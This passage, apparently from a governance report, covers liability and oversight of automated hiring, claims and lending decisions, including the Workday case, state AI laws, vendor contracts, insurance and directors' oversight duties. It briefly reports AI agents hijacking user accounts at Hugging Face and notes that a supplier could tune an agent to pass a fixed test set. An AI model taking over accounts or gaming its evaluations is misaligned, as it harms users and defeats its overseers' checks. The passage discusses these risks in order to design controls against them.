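Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that two different companies built the features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It argues that the court would therefore have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an employer's agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority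 of the 15,000.

It also challenges the plaintiffs' evidence. Their expert gave no opinion on causation and didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't.

That last comparison weakens the declarations as evidence that the AI caused the rejections, but it doesn't show that the AI had no effect. Most applications fail at both groups of employers, so if a tool raised older applicants' rejection rate from 90% to 94%, the increase would be almost impossible to notice in individual accounts. Only comparing rejection rates between the two groups could reveal it.

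Evidence is also lacking partly because Workday's contracts helped it avoid handing over its customers' applicant data. In 2025 Workday confirmed that it could identify an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer consented. Still, the plaintiffs have the burden of proof, and a gap in the records doesn't count in their favour just because they didn't create it.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the 15,000 people would have to bring their claims separately, like the owners of written-off cars who couldn't sue State Farm together. Few people could pay for a statistical study of a hiring system over one rejected application, so the decision may matter nearly as much as a verdict.

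### Executive Order 14281

An order President Trump signed on 23 April 2025 directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss, citing its own guidance on checking hiring software for adverse impact. That guidance is no longer on the agency's website.

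The order changes what federal agencies do, but it can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, and private applicants can still sue under it. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), published by a law firm that represents employers, warns them that the EEOC's new priorities don't protect them from private claims or state laws.

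The order also does not affect claims of intentional discrimination. In 2023 the EEOC settled with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose application software asked for a date of birth and automatically rejected women aged 55 or over. Because the age rule was explicit, challenging it did not require a disparate-impact claim. Modern ranking tools rarely contain such a rule, so the loss of federal enforcement of disparate-impact claims matters more for them.

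A federal investigator can demand an employer's records before anyone sues. Mobley needed almost 17 months to get his complaint past a motion to dismiss. According to experts cited in Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), there are few such lawsuits because applicants often don't know that an employer used AI and because suing over new technology is complicated. The executive order makes both problems worse.

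### Illinois, Connecticut and Colorado

States have taken different approaches to the same problem.

| | Main rule on liability | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Employers may not use AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect | 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim | 1 October 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Fault is divided between developer and deployer | 1 January 2027 |

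The Illinois law may help older applicants most. The federal appeals court in Chicago, whose rulings bind federal courts in Illinois, doesn't let applicants bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. The Illinois law covers the AI's effect, so it gives them another way to bring a claim.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes Connecticut's rule as going further on employers' liability than any comparable state law. I doubt the rule changes many outcomes, because an employer who blamed its software would probably have lost anyway. It does remove an argument that could have taken months to litigate, since an employer can't use the tool as a defence if it influenced the decision, and otherwise the employer made the decision itself.

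Neither rule settles what the supplier owes, but Colorado's does, by dividing liability according to fault. Suppose a developer trained a model on biased data and an employer then set an unusually strict cut-off. If a court found the developer 70% at fault for a $50,000 loss, the developer would owe $35,000 and the employer $15,000. This seems fairer than making the employer pay for a flaw it couldn't see. But if each company owes only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, the applicant could recover just $15,000. Dividing fault also requires evidence about who chose the data, the settings and the cut-off, and much of that depends on the contract between the two companies.

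### What the contract should cover

Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* advises employers to audit their suppliers and ask for documentation. An employer can also calculate impact ratios from its own applicants' results without knowing how the model works. A lawyer quoted by Bracewell (2025) is therefore too pessimistic in objecting that the required bias testing is nearly impossible because most AI tools are "black boxes". However, the employer needs the supplier's help to find out why a gap between groups exists or whether another version of the tool would reduce it.

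The contract should therefore give the employer access to test results for each type of job, including the number of people tested and the model version. An average across all customers isn't enough, as the pymetrics data showed. Suppliers may be reluctant to share tests their lawyers commissioned, because doing so could forfeit legal privilege. The employer can ask for a separate test that was never meant to be confidential.

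When the supplier changes the model, earlier test results go out of date and the employer's pass mark may no longer be suitable. The employer should get notice before a change, say 30 days, and a chance to run both versions on the same past applications. A right to audit would let it have an independent tester submit paired CVs to the live system, which some suppliers' terms might otherwise forbid.

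Logs matter most in a dispute. For each applicant, they should record the model version, the settings, the score, what the recruiter saw and who made the final decision. With these records, Workday and the plaintiffs could work out fairly quickly which of the 15,000 people Workday's AI had scored. Companies also need to keep the records for years. Federal rules generally require private employers to keep job applications for only one year, but the age discrimination collective action goes back to 2020.

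An employer that finds a serious problem with the tool needs the right to suspend it immediately without paying a penalty. That right is of little use if nobody can do the work by hand, and reading every application for a popular job could take one recruiter weeks. The employer should plan a simpler fallback, such as checking applications against a few essential requirements and then choosing at random whom to interview from those that meet them.

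Small employers will struggle to negotiate any of this with a supplier that has more than 11,500 customers. They can still compare suppliers' standard terms before they buy, and keep their own records of who applied and what happened to each application.

### Indemnities and insurance

An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's losses. It doesn't affect the applicant's claim against the employer, because she never signed the contract. If she wins, the employer has to pay her and then recover the money from the supplier. A lawyer quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) says the EEOC has made "very clear" that employers are liable for their suppliers' mistakes. The EEOC is now less likely to bring such a case, but a private plaintiff can make the same argument.

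The indemnity may also cover less than the employer expects. Suppose an employer owes applicants $2 million and the supplier's contract caps its liability at a year's fees, $150,000. The employer must pay the other $1.85 million. The supplier may refuse to pay even the $150,000 if the employer changed the recommended settings, and it can't pay if it has gone bankrupt after similar claims from 50 other customers. If a court orders the employer to change its hiring process, the supplier can't do that for it.

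Insurance is another source of money, but insurers are becoming more cautious about AI. In Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026), Michelle Worrall of Resilience, which arranges cyber insurance, says many insurers have "tapped their brakes" since OpenAI's agents hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She expects insurers to keep changing the AI amendments they attach to policies. Insurers have become more cautious even though global cyber insurance prices have fallen for 13 straight quarters, which would normally encourage them to offer broader cover.

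The type of policy matters as much as the amendment. Cyber insurance mainly covers incidents such as data breaches, so an employer accused of discrimination would usually turn to its employment practices policy, and a supplier to its professional liability policy. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. These should make little difference to hiring claims, which general liability policies usually exclude already.

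A broad exclusion in an employment policy would be far more damaging. If it removed cover for any loss arising from the use of AI, the insurer might pay when a recruiter wrongly rejects older applicants, but not when she uses a ranking tool to do so. The insurer and the employer could then argue about what counts as AI, much as Cigna and its critics do over PxDx. Before switching a tool on, an employer should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers discrimination claims over automated scores and rankings.

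## How executives control automated decisions

Executives control automated systems by deciding which ones the company uses, what each one may do and who can switch it off. They can do more at this stage than after a system has caused harm, when an indemnity or insurance policy pays for it.

The insurer in the earlier example receives 100,000 claims a year. It plans to buy a fraud model that will flag 6,500 of them, including 4,900 honest ones. Unflagged claims will go straight to payment, and flagged claims will go to investigators. After each investigation, the software will recommend paying or refusing the claim, and a claims handler will decide.

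| Control | Who does it | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Departments report their tools; the risk team checks the list | A dated entry for each tool, including suppliers' tools |
| Ranking by possible harm | Risk team, with claims staff and lawyers | The rank and the reasons for it |
| Business owner | Chief executive names one manager | The manager's signed acceptance |
| Written purpose | Owner | A page of permitted and forbidden uses |
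| Independent testing | People who didn't build the tool and don't report to its owner | A test report that includes the failures |
| Approval | An executive whose bonus doesn't depend on the savings | A signed decision with conditions and an expiry date |
| Limited release | Owner and data team | A comparison with claims handled the old way |
| Monitoring | Data team measures; owner acts | Regular figures, and a note of what the owner did about them |
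| Complaints | Customer service | Complaints linked to the tool and its version |
| Incident response | A duty manager who can switch the tool off | A timed log and a list of affected customers |
| Retirement | Owner and IT department | A list of everything that used the output, and an archived copy |

Many companies already divide this kind of work into the "three lines of defence" that Caetano and colleagues describe. The business unit manages its own risks, a separate risk team advises and checks it, and internal audit reports to the board on both.

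### Finding every tool

If an insurer lists only its IT department's AI projects, it will miss much of the AI it uses. Suppliers add AI features to software the insurer already has, and a claims handler may be pasting letters into a chatbot. The risk team will find more by checking invoices and asking each claims team what it looks at before refusing a claim. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards agency, includes an inventory of AI systems and a backup plan for when a supplier's high-risk system fails.

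A narrow definition can leave important tools off the list. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other bank regulators, excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. An insurer that copied this definition could omit a rule that holds every theft claim without a receipt, even though claimants would wait just as long as if a neural network had flagged their claims.

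Examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, may classify a system by what happens if it fails, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, regardless of its technical sophistication (OCC, 2026). The OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.

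### When another team reuses a harmless score

Suppose the insurer has a supplier's tool that scores how complete each claimant's paperwork is, so that staff know whom to remind. The risk team rightly ranks it as low risk, since the worst likely mistake is an unnecessary email. A year later, the fraud team notices that fraudulent claims tend to have incomplete paperwork and feeds the score into its model. The tool hasn't changed, but a tenant claiming for a fire that burned her receipts now has to wait for an investigator.

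Australia's "robodebt" scandal, which Caetano and colleagues recount, was a similar case on a national scale. When tax and welfare records didn't match, officials used to gather more evidence before deciding that someone owed money. From 2015 a new system sent a letter automatically and raised a debt if the recipient didn't reply. It calculated debts as if people earned their income evenly over the year, so someone who earned $26,000 in six months and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The government eventually agreed to repay more than A$750 million and cancel over A$1.7 billion of debts.

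The inventory should therefore record who receives each tool's output, and a new use should require a new ranking. The insurer can enforce this by making each team request access to the paperwork score, because a policy that relies on the fraud team remembering to mention a new use probably won't work.

### From ranking to approval

The fraud model ranks high because a false flag can seriously harm an honest claimant, and paying her eventually doesn't fully reverse the harm.

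It then needs an owner, in this case the head of motor claims. Caetano and colleagues warn that managers may feel unqualified to answer for software, while developers don't feel responsible for a business they know little about. They cite an Australian royal commission on banking. At least two of its case studies involved errors in automated lending systems that lasted a long time, either because no accountable person noticed them or because nobody did enough about them.

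The owner writes down what the model is for. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what a bank's document may cover: what the system is and isn't designed to do, who may use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. For the fraud model, the owner should state that a flag is a reason to review a claim but never to refuse it.

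Testers then check the model for accuracy and discrimination. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve calls good checking "effective challenge" and says the people doing it need expertise, independence and enough standing to get things changed. Standing is easy to overlook. If a junior analyst without it finds that the model flags too many honest claims, the head of claims may launch it anyway.

The guidance also allows a bank to use a model before testing is complete if it needs to, provided that it pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use. An insurer that allows this should put an end date on the approval, because otherwise the model could stay in use without the testing ever being finished.

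### Starting with 2,500 claims

The insurer can first have the model score claims without anyone acting on the scores. It can then use the model on a random 10% of claims for three months, or 2,500 claims, and handle the rest as before. The model would wrongly flag about 120 honest people, compared with more than 1,200 if the insurer used it on every claim. Because the claims are chosen at random, a clear difference in waiting times between the two groups is probably due to the model.

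The pilot is too small to show whether the model treats groups equally. If a group makes up 15% of honest claimants and the model treats groups equally, about 18 of the 120 false flags would fall on its members, but chance could easily make that 10 or 26. The insurer has to keep measuring after the full launch.

### Limits that trigger action

Executives should set limits before launch, because afterwards someone can usually explain away a bad number. These limits are examples for this insurer, and another company's would depend on its own claims.

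| Measure | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the week's claims flagged (6.5% expected) | Above 8.5% | Duty manager checks the same day and may suspend the model |
| Flagged claims later cleared (75% expected) | Above 80% in a month | Owner raises the threshold or explains in writing why not |
| Delay to honest claimants | More than one in ten cleared claimants waited over 45 days | Owner adds investigators or flags fewer claims |
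| Difference between groups | One group's honest claims flagged at 1.25 times another's rate, beyond what chance would explain | Independent testers investigate; the approving executive decides whether to pause |
| Staff overrides of recommendations | Below 2% or above 20% | Risk team plants test cases to find out why |
| Successful appeals | Three with the same cause in a quarter | Staff look for every similar refusal |
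| Sample of unappealed refusals | Any wrong refusal | Staff correct it, trace the cause and enlarge the sample |

Most of the measures depend on investigations or appeals that may take months, so the insurer also needs the weekly flag rate, which can expose a fault within days. A high flag rate doesn't prove there is a fault, since a real fraud ring would raise it too.

The person who runs the system shouldn't control how the company counts cleared claims. A flagged claim doesn't count as cleared while it is open, so a manager close to the 80% limit could stay under it by closing honest claims slowly. One remedy is to count any flagged claim still open after 60 days as cleared until investigators show otherwise.

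### A clean sample of 149 refusals

Suppose the insurer refuses 3,000 claims a year, some for fraud and some because the policy doesn't cover the loss, and 100 policyholders appeal. To learn about the other 2,900, it asks independent reviewers to re-examine a random sample. If a share *p* of the refusals are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

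If the error rate is 2%, a random sample of 149 decisions has about a 95% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.98^149). A sample of 148 falls just short of 95%.

If the reviewers find no errors, an executive can report only that an error rate of 2% or more would probably have produced at least one in the sample. If 1% of the refusals were wrong, 29 people would have lost money they were owed, and the reviewers would still have about a 22% chance of finding none of the errors. At 0.5%, that chance would be nearly half.

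The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they notice only seven in ten, the chance of finding at least one error at a 2% error rate drops to 88%, and the insurer would need 213 files to bring it back to 95%. As in the audit of health refusals suggested earlier, reviewers should ask for any missing documents. The sample should also include claims that people abandoned during an investigation, because some of these people were owed money even though they never received a refusal.

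If the insurer finds one error in a sample of 149 files, the overall error rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 3.7%. Four quarterly samples of that size with no errors, 596 files in all, would be good evidence that the rate was below about 0.5%, as long as the system hadn't changed during the year.

### Complaints, incidents and retirement

Customers used to complain to the employee who had made the decision. With an automated system, the complaint may go to a call centre, where staff record six weeks without a reply to an insurance claim as slow service, even if the delay began when a model flagged the claim. If staff can see the flag, they can link the complaint to the model, and twenty similar complaints may show a pattern before the monthly figures do.

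Suppose the supplier updates the model on a Monday, and the new version treats a missing receipt as a refusal to provide one. By Friday it has flagged 11% of the week's claims, about 210 instead of the usual 125. The duty manager switches the model off that afternoon, and staff go back to the old written rules. The insurer then re-examines all 210 claims, pays the honest ones and repairs any damage from the delay. If it had waited three months for investigations to produce the clearance figures, about 1,100 extra people would have been flagged.

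Switching the system off only works if the duty manager can do it without asking the head of claims, who may be counting on the savings. Under one item in NIST's framework, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, companies should have a way to override or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and the people responsible should know who they are. They should also practise, because a team that has never gone back to the old rules may not remember them when it needs to.

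Guidance on AI incidents is still developing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 participants, who discussed gaps in how companies prepare for and respond to incidents. NIST still plans to update its guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide the work.

To retire a model, the insurer has to cancel the subscription, and its IT department has to find every system that still receives the scores. Lawyers may need the old version and its records for years. The model's flags may also remain in the claims database, where the next developer could treat them as evidence of fraud. The insurer should mark them as unproven unless an investigator confirmed them.

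### Managers paid for lower claims costs

Suppose the 4,900 honest people the model flags each accept $300 less than they are owed so that the wait will end. The insurer saves $1.47 million a year. If the head of claims earns a bonus for lower claims costs, she is paid partly for the model's mistakes, even if she has never asked anyone to underpay a claim.

The bank guidance mentions conflicting incentives between the people who develop a model and those who validate it. Separating the two groups helps but doesn't solve this problem, because underpaying claims benefits the whole company. An independent tester who looks only for losses to the insurer would count a wrongly delayed payment as harmless.

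Caetano and colleagues suggest including effects on customers in performance measures and removing people with serious conflicts of interest from key decisions about a system's design. The insurer could pay the bonus only on fraud that investigators have confirmed, and reduce it for every honest claimant who waited more than 45 days. It would still need an outside check on what counts as confirmed fraud. Risk and compliance staff told the researchers that many organisations tacitly encourage people to under-report risk, so a system's owner shouldn't be the only person who ranks its risk.

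### Agents that change between reviews

An annual review works only if the system stays roughly the same all year, and an AI agent may not stay the same for a week. The supplier can replace the underlying model, a team leader can rewrite the instructions, and someone can give the agent access to another database. If an agent changes every week, an annual review examines only one of the 52 versions used that year.

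An insurer should check its AI claims agent whenever the agent changes, whatever the date. It could keep 500 past claims with known correct outcomes and run every new version on them before release. If the new version decides more than five of them differently, a person reviews those claims before the change goes live. Small changes may add up, so the insurer should compare each version with the one it originally approved as well as with the previous one. It should also replace some of the 500 claims regularly, since a supplier that knew them could tune the agent to pass.

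The agent's permissions matter at least as much as its accuracy. Suppose it can close files that lack documents and does this 400 times a day. A supervisor who checks every Friday could find 2,000 wrongly closed files. If the software instead stops the agent after 50 closures until someone has checked a sample, at most 50 files can be wrongly closed between checks. The Friday check is roughly what regulators call human-on-the-loop, where a person monitors the system and can intervene, though checking once a week is a weak version of it. With human-in-the-loop, a person approves each action first, which is safer but makes the agent much slower. The insurer could require approval for refusals and closures and let the agent request documents by itself.

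### NIST, ISO and the banks

Three documents give companies a starting point for these controls.

| | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Voluntary list of outcomes and actions | Standard for a company's AI management system | Non-binding guidance on models |
| Written for | Any organisation | Any organisation | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
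| Main concern | Harm to people and society as well as the company | The company's process for managing AI, including its effects on people | Adverse financial consequences |
| Outside certificate | No | Yes | No |
| Latest version | 2023; revision in progress | 2023 | April 2026 |

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) covers the widest range of harms. The White House told NIST in July 2025 to revise it and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST apparently hadn't released the revised version by early December 2026.

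On 17 April 2026, new bank guidance replaced SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that had shaped model controls well beyond banking. The new guidance has sensible advice on testing, suppliers' models and reuse, but it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples are mostly the bank's own losses and mistakes. An insurer that borrowed this definition could rate its fraud model as low risk because the model's mistakes harm honest claimants rather than the insurer. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

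The April guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, though the consultancy KPMG (2026) reported that the agencies planned to ask for information about both. The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with its framework for examiners, which uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order. The framework covers reassessing AI after material changes, monitoring it in real time and suspending agents, but Morrison Foerster notes that it sets no enforceable requirements. None of this binds insurers, which answer to state regulators.

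ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps with NIST's framework enough that a company can reuse much of its work from one for the other. NIST matched the items in its framework to the standard's final draft. For example, it linked the item on periodic review to the clauses on assessing risks, treating them and assessing a system's impact. Companies can hire an outside auditor to certify that they meet the standard; ISO doesn't issue certificates itself.

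A certificate is evidence that an auditor found that a company's management system, within a stated scope, met the standard's requirements. It has some value, since the company must at least have written procedures and records to show the auditor, but it doesn't establish that any particular model is accurate, fair or lawful. An insurer could certify the part of its business that runs a customer service chatbot and leave out the fraud model, so a buyer or regulator should read the scope first. A supplier's certificate also doesn't cover the threshold that the insurer later chooses.

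### Whether the controls change outcomes

NIST published its framework in 2023 but left measuring its effectiveness to future projects. The nine benefits NIST expected all concern how organisations work, such as clearer policies and better information sharing, so a company could achieve all of them without paying honest claimants any sooner.

Surveys of company policy can't show whether companies follow their procedures, because a company can truthfully report having a procedure that nobody follows. Official checks may also miss problems. When New York City reviewed companies' compliance with its hiring-audit law, it found one problem where the state comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones.

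Some evidence suggests that companies change their products when test results are public. Caetano and colleagues describe a 2018 study which found that face recognition systems from IBM and Microsoft were less accurate for women and people of colour. When researchers tested the systems again in 2019, both had improved and the gaps had narrowed. Amazon's system, which wasn't in the first study, performed worse and had much larger gaps, though Amazon disputed the findings. The researchers credited public pressure for the improvements. But the comparison covers only three companies, and IBM and Microsoft had said in 2018 that better versions were already on the way. The evidence also comes from outside testers, who could embarrass a company in a way that its own risk team can't.

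Robodebt removed an earlier requirement that a person establish that a debt existed. Its results support the narrower point that removing a control can do great harm, but one failure can't show how often such a check prevents harm elsewhere, or which of the eleven controls in the table is worth its cost.

An insurer could test the controls on its own claims. If it has 20 claims teams, it could introduce the new limits and the refusal samples in ten teams chosen at random, and in the other ten six months later. Independent reviewers would examine refusals from all 20 without knowing which teams had the new controls. If waiting times for honest claimants and the share of wrong refusals were the same in both groups, the insurer would have reason to doubt that the controls made much difference, even if the paperwork was complete.

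## What boards must oversee

Executives are responsible for running the insurer's fraud model. The board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss her, decides how much harm to customers the company will accept to lower costs. It must then check whether executives stay within that limit. Most directors work part-time and meet only a few times a year, so they depend heavily on what others tell them.

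### What to leave to executives

The head of claims should choose the score at which the model flags a claim, because she knows the claims and can change the threshold quickly. The board should approve the limits on harm, because an executive with a savings target has a reason to set them too loosely. One such limit is that no more than one in ten claimants who are flagged and then cleared may wait over 45 days.

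The board should also list the uses of AI that need its approval. For this insurer, the list might include refusing claims without a person's involvement, setting personal prices for cover that people are legally required to buy, and rejecting job applicants whose CVs nobody has read. The list doesn't need to include a chatbot that gives office opening hours.

One committee should monitor these systems between board meetings. Internal auditors and outside testers should report to it directly, and sometimes meet it without executives present, so that it doesn't rely only on what managers such as the head of claims choose to pass on. When the committee receives a warning, its minutes should record what it ordered, who has to do it and when directors will check.

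### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law largely determines what shareholders can demand of directors. Shareholders who think directors neglected their duties can sue on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. Any damages normally go to the company, so a customer whose insurer wrongly refused her claim gets nothing directly from such a suit, even if she owns shares.

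Directors rarely have to pay damages for carelessness, because Delaware law lets companies shield them from such damages and most large companies do. Shareholders therefore have to prove disloyalty, which in an oversight case means that directors acted in bad faith. These cases are called Caremark claims, after a 1996 ruling. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) recounts that the judge in that ruling described the theory behind them as "possibly the most difficult" in corporate law.

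In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it. The second failure usually involves ignoring red flags, meaning signs of wrongdoing that had reached the directors.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the leading example of the first route. The company, Blue Bell, made only ice cream, and three people died after eating contaminated products. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee dealt with food safety, directors had no schedule for discussing it, and managers passed on some good news about safety but not the reports that contradicted it. The Delaware Supreme Court held that these alleged facts supported an inference that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors have wide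 freedom to design a system, but they must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try", in the words quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery expressly held for the first time that officers, the executives who run the company, owe this duty too. The judge refused to dismiss a claim that McDonald's head of human resources had failed to deal with sexual harassment, though he later dismissed the claims against the directors, according to the law firm Goodwin (2023). In the January opinion, *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), he noted that boards rely on officers for relevant and timely information. An insurer's head of claims who deliberately hid a pattern of unlawful refusals could therefore be liable even if the directors knew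 nothing about it.

### Why these claims usually fail

Shareholders must normally ask the board to sue before they can do so themselves. They can skip this step if at least half of the directors couldn't judge the request impartially, for example because they face a substantial likelihood of liability. Shareholders have to show this with specific facts before they can use the lawsuit to obtain evidence. They can inspect some company records before suing, and the outcome often depends on the board's minutes.

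Regular reporting gives directors a strong defence. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing plane in flight because workers had left out its bolts. Shareholders sued, citing dozens of alleged red flags in reports to the board. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that the judge dismissed the suit in August because the reports showed directors doing their job. The board had also agreed to slow production for safety. A red flag must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies "a conscious disregard of duty".

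Walgreens, the American pharmacy chain, used software that dispensed insulin pens in full boxes of five by default, and it paid $209.2 million to settle the government's allegations of improper billing. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*, the court dismissed shareholders' claims that the board had failed in its oversight, because the board had made a good-faith effort to monitor compliance. Directors had discussed a related whistleblower lawsuit at several meetings, and Walgreens eventually changed the default.

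The bad-faith test has a sensible purpose, because directors would have a reason to ask for fewer reports if every report of a problem could later make them liable. But the test also protects boards with mediocre systems, so passing it is only weak evidence that a board oversees its models well.

Some claims survive a motion to dismiss, which gives shareholders more leverage to negotiate a settlement. An earlier suit over safety at Boeing ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind. Cadwalader's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims In Shareholder Derivative Action* (2025) describes a more recent case, in which a Delaware judge largely refused to dismiss claims against leaders of Regions Financial, a bank accused of charging illegal overdraft fees.

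### A board that hears only about savings

Suppose the insurer's board sees one slide a quarter about the fraud model, showing how many claims the model flagged and how much money it saved. Nobody tells the directors how many valid claims the company refused or how long honest claimants waited.

Under the first route, the outcome would depend on what the board received besides the slide. Courts look most closely at "mission critical" risks, such as food safety for an ice cream company. An insurer's main product is a promise to pay valid claims, and state law regulates how it handles them, so a court could well treat lawful claims handling the same way. If no committee oversaw it and two years of minutes never mentioned it, the board would look much like Blue Bell's. The slide wouldn't help, since Blue Bell's directors had also received favorable information. But if a risk committee got regular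 reports on complaints and legal compliance in claims, the suit would probably fail, even if the model's mistakes didn't appear in those reports.

The second route requires a warning that reached the directors. Three successful appeals with the same cause would probably be too ambiguous. The evidence would be much stronger if auditors had told the directors in a memo that staff were breaking state law by using the model's flags to refuse valid claims, and stronger still if the directors kept the model because it saved money.

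Directors cannot choose to break the law, but they can decide which business risks to take. Shareholders might therefore never have a claim over a practice that is lawful but hard on customers, such as investigating honest people for longer than necessary.

A board that avoids reports gives up its best defence against the first route, although not knowing does protect directors from the second.

### Wells Fargo and UnitedHealth

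No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The closest case with an outcome is from a federal court in California, which applied Delaware law to the directors of the American bank Wells Fargo.

Wells Fargo used an automated system to decide on mortgages. In 2020 the bank approved 47% of refinancing applications from Black homeowners and 72% of those from white homeowners. These figures don't account for differences in applicants' finances, but shareholders alleged that the system rated borrowers in mostly Black neighbourhoods as riskier than similar white borrowers elsewhere. They also quoted an employee who called the gap a long-term problem and wrote that "no one seems to listen".

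In *In re Wells Fargo & Company Hiring Practices Derivative Litigation* (2024), the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California based her order largely on the board's records. The bank had given shareholders nearly 7,000 pages. For the 20 months from August 2020, those pages showed one discussion of the bank's own compliance with fair-lending law, in a committee that wasn't responsible for overseeing it. Directors had also received training on fair lending, but the judge distinguished general training from reports on how well the bank was complying. She let the lending claim go ahead.

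She dismissed a second claim, that managers had held fake interviews with women and minority candidates to meet a diversity target. The board had received regular updates on hiring diversity, and the judge didn't consider that issue mission critical for a bank. Shareholders may therefore find it harder to sue over a discriminatory CV-ranking tool than over a claims or lending model, unless recruitment is the company's main business.

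The case settled before trial. In May 2026 the judge approved the settlement, which requires the bank to create a $100 million fund to help low- and moderate-income people with mortgages. The directors' insurers will also pay the bank $10 million, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo settles lawsuit alleging hiring, lending discrimination*. Wells Fargo denied wrongdoing. The reported terms don't require the directors to pay anything themselves.

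A suit against UnitedHealth's directors and officers concerns health claims more directly. Cohen Milstein's *Verified Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) alleges that they ignored public warnings and let the company cut off rehabilitation in line with an algorithm's predictions. It cites a June 2026 report by a federal inspector general, which found that UnitedHealth members won 99.7% of their appeals over refusals of rehabilitation and similar care. As with the nH Predict figure, that percentage doesn't show how many unappealed refusals were wrong, but a board that learned of it would have had good reason to order a review of those refusals.

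The suit also covers Medicare billing, cybersecurity and share sales, so a settlement might reveal little about the algorithm. Claims Journal (2026) reports that UnitedHealth declined to comment on the allegations, though the company has defended its practices in the past. Much of the evidence about what directors knew is blacked out in the public version. If the hidden passages show directors discussing the refusals and ordering changes, the Boeing ruling will help the directors.

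A Cigna shareholder sued in 2023 for records on the legality and financial effects of PxDx, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna sued by shareholder following ProPublica report on mass claim denials*. Other shareholder suits about AI have little to do with decisions about customers. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) describes one that accuses Adobe's board of letting the company train its AI on copyrighted work.

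### Carelessness in Britain and Australia

British and Australian directors can breach their duty without acting in bad faith. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, a director must show the care, skill and diligence reasonably expected of someone in that role. A director with special expertise must meet a higher standard, so a former data scientist on the insurer's board couldn't plead ignorance of false positives. Unlike Delaware companies, British companies can't exempt directors from liability for negligence. But their shareholders need a court's permission to continue a derivative claim, and such claims are rare.

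Australia's Corporations Act imposes a similar duty, and the country's corporate regulator, ASIC, can ask a court to fine or ban directors who breach it. In 2011 a court found that directors of Centro, a property group, had breached the duty by approving accounts that classified more than a billion dollars of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on management and the auditors, but the judge held that they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the error themselves.

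An Australian director who saw only the savings slide and never asked about refusals would therefore face greater legal risk than an American one. ASIC would still have to show a foreseeable risk of harm to the company, but it could argue that unlawful refusals expose the insurer to fines, lawsuits and lost customers.

### What insurance regulators expect

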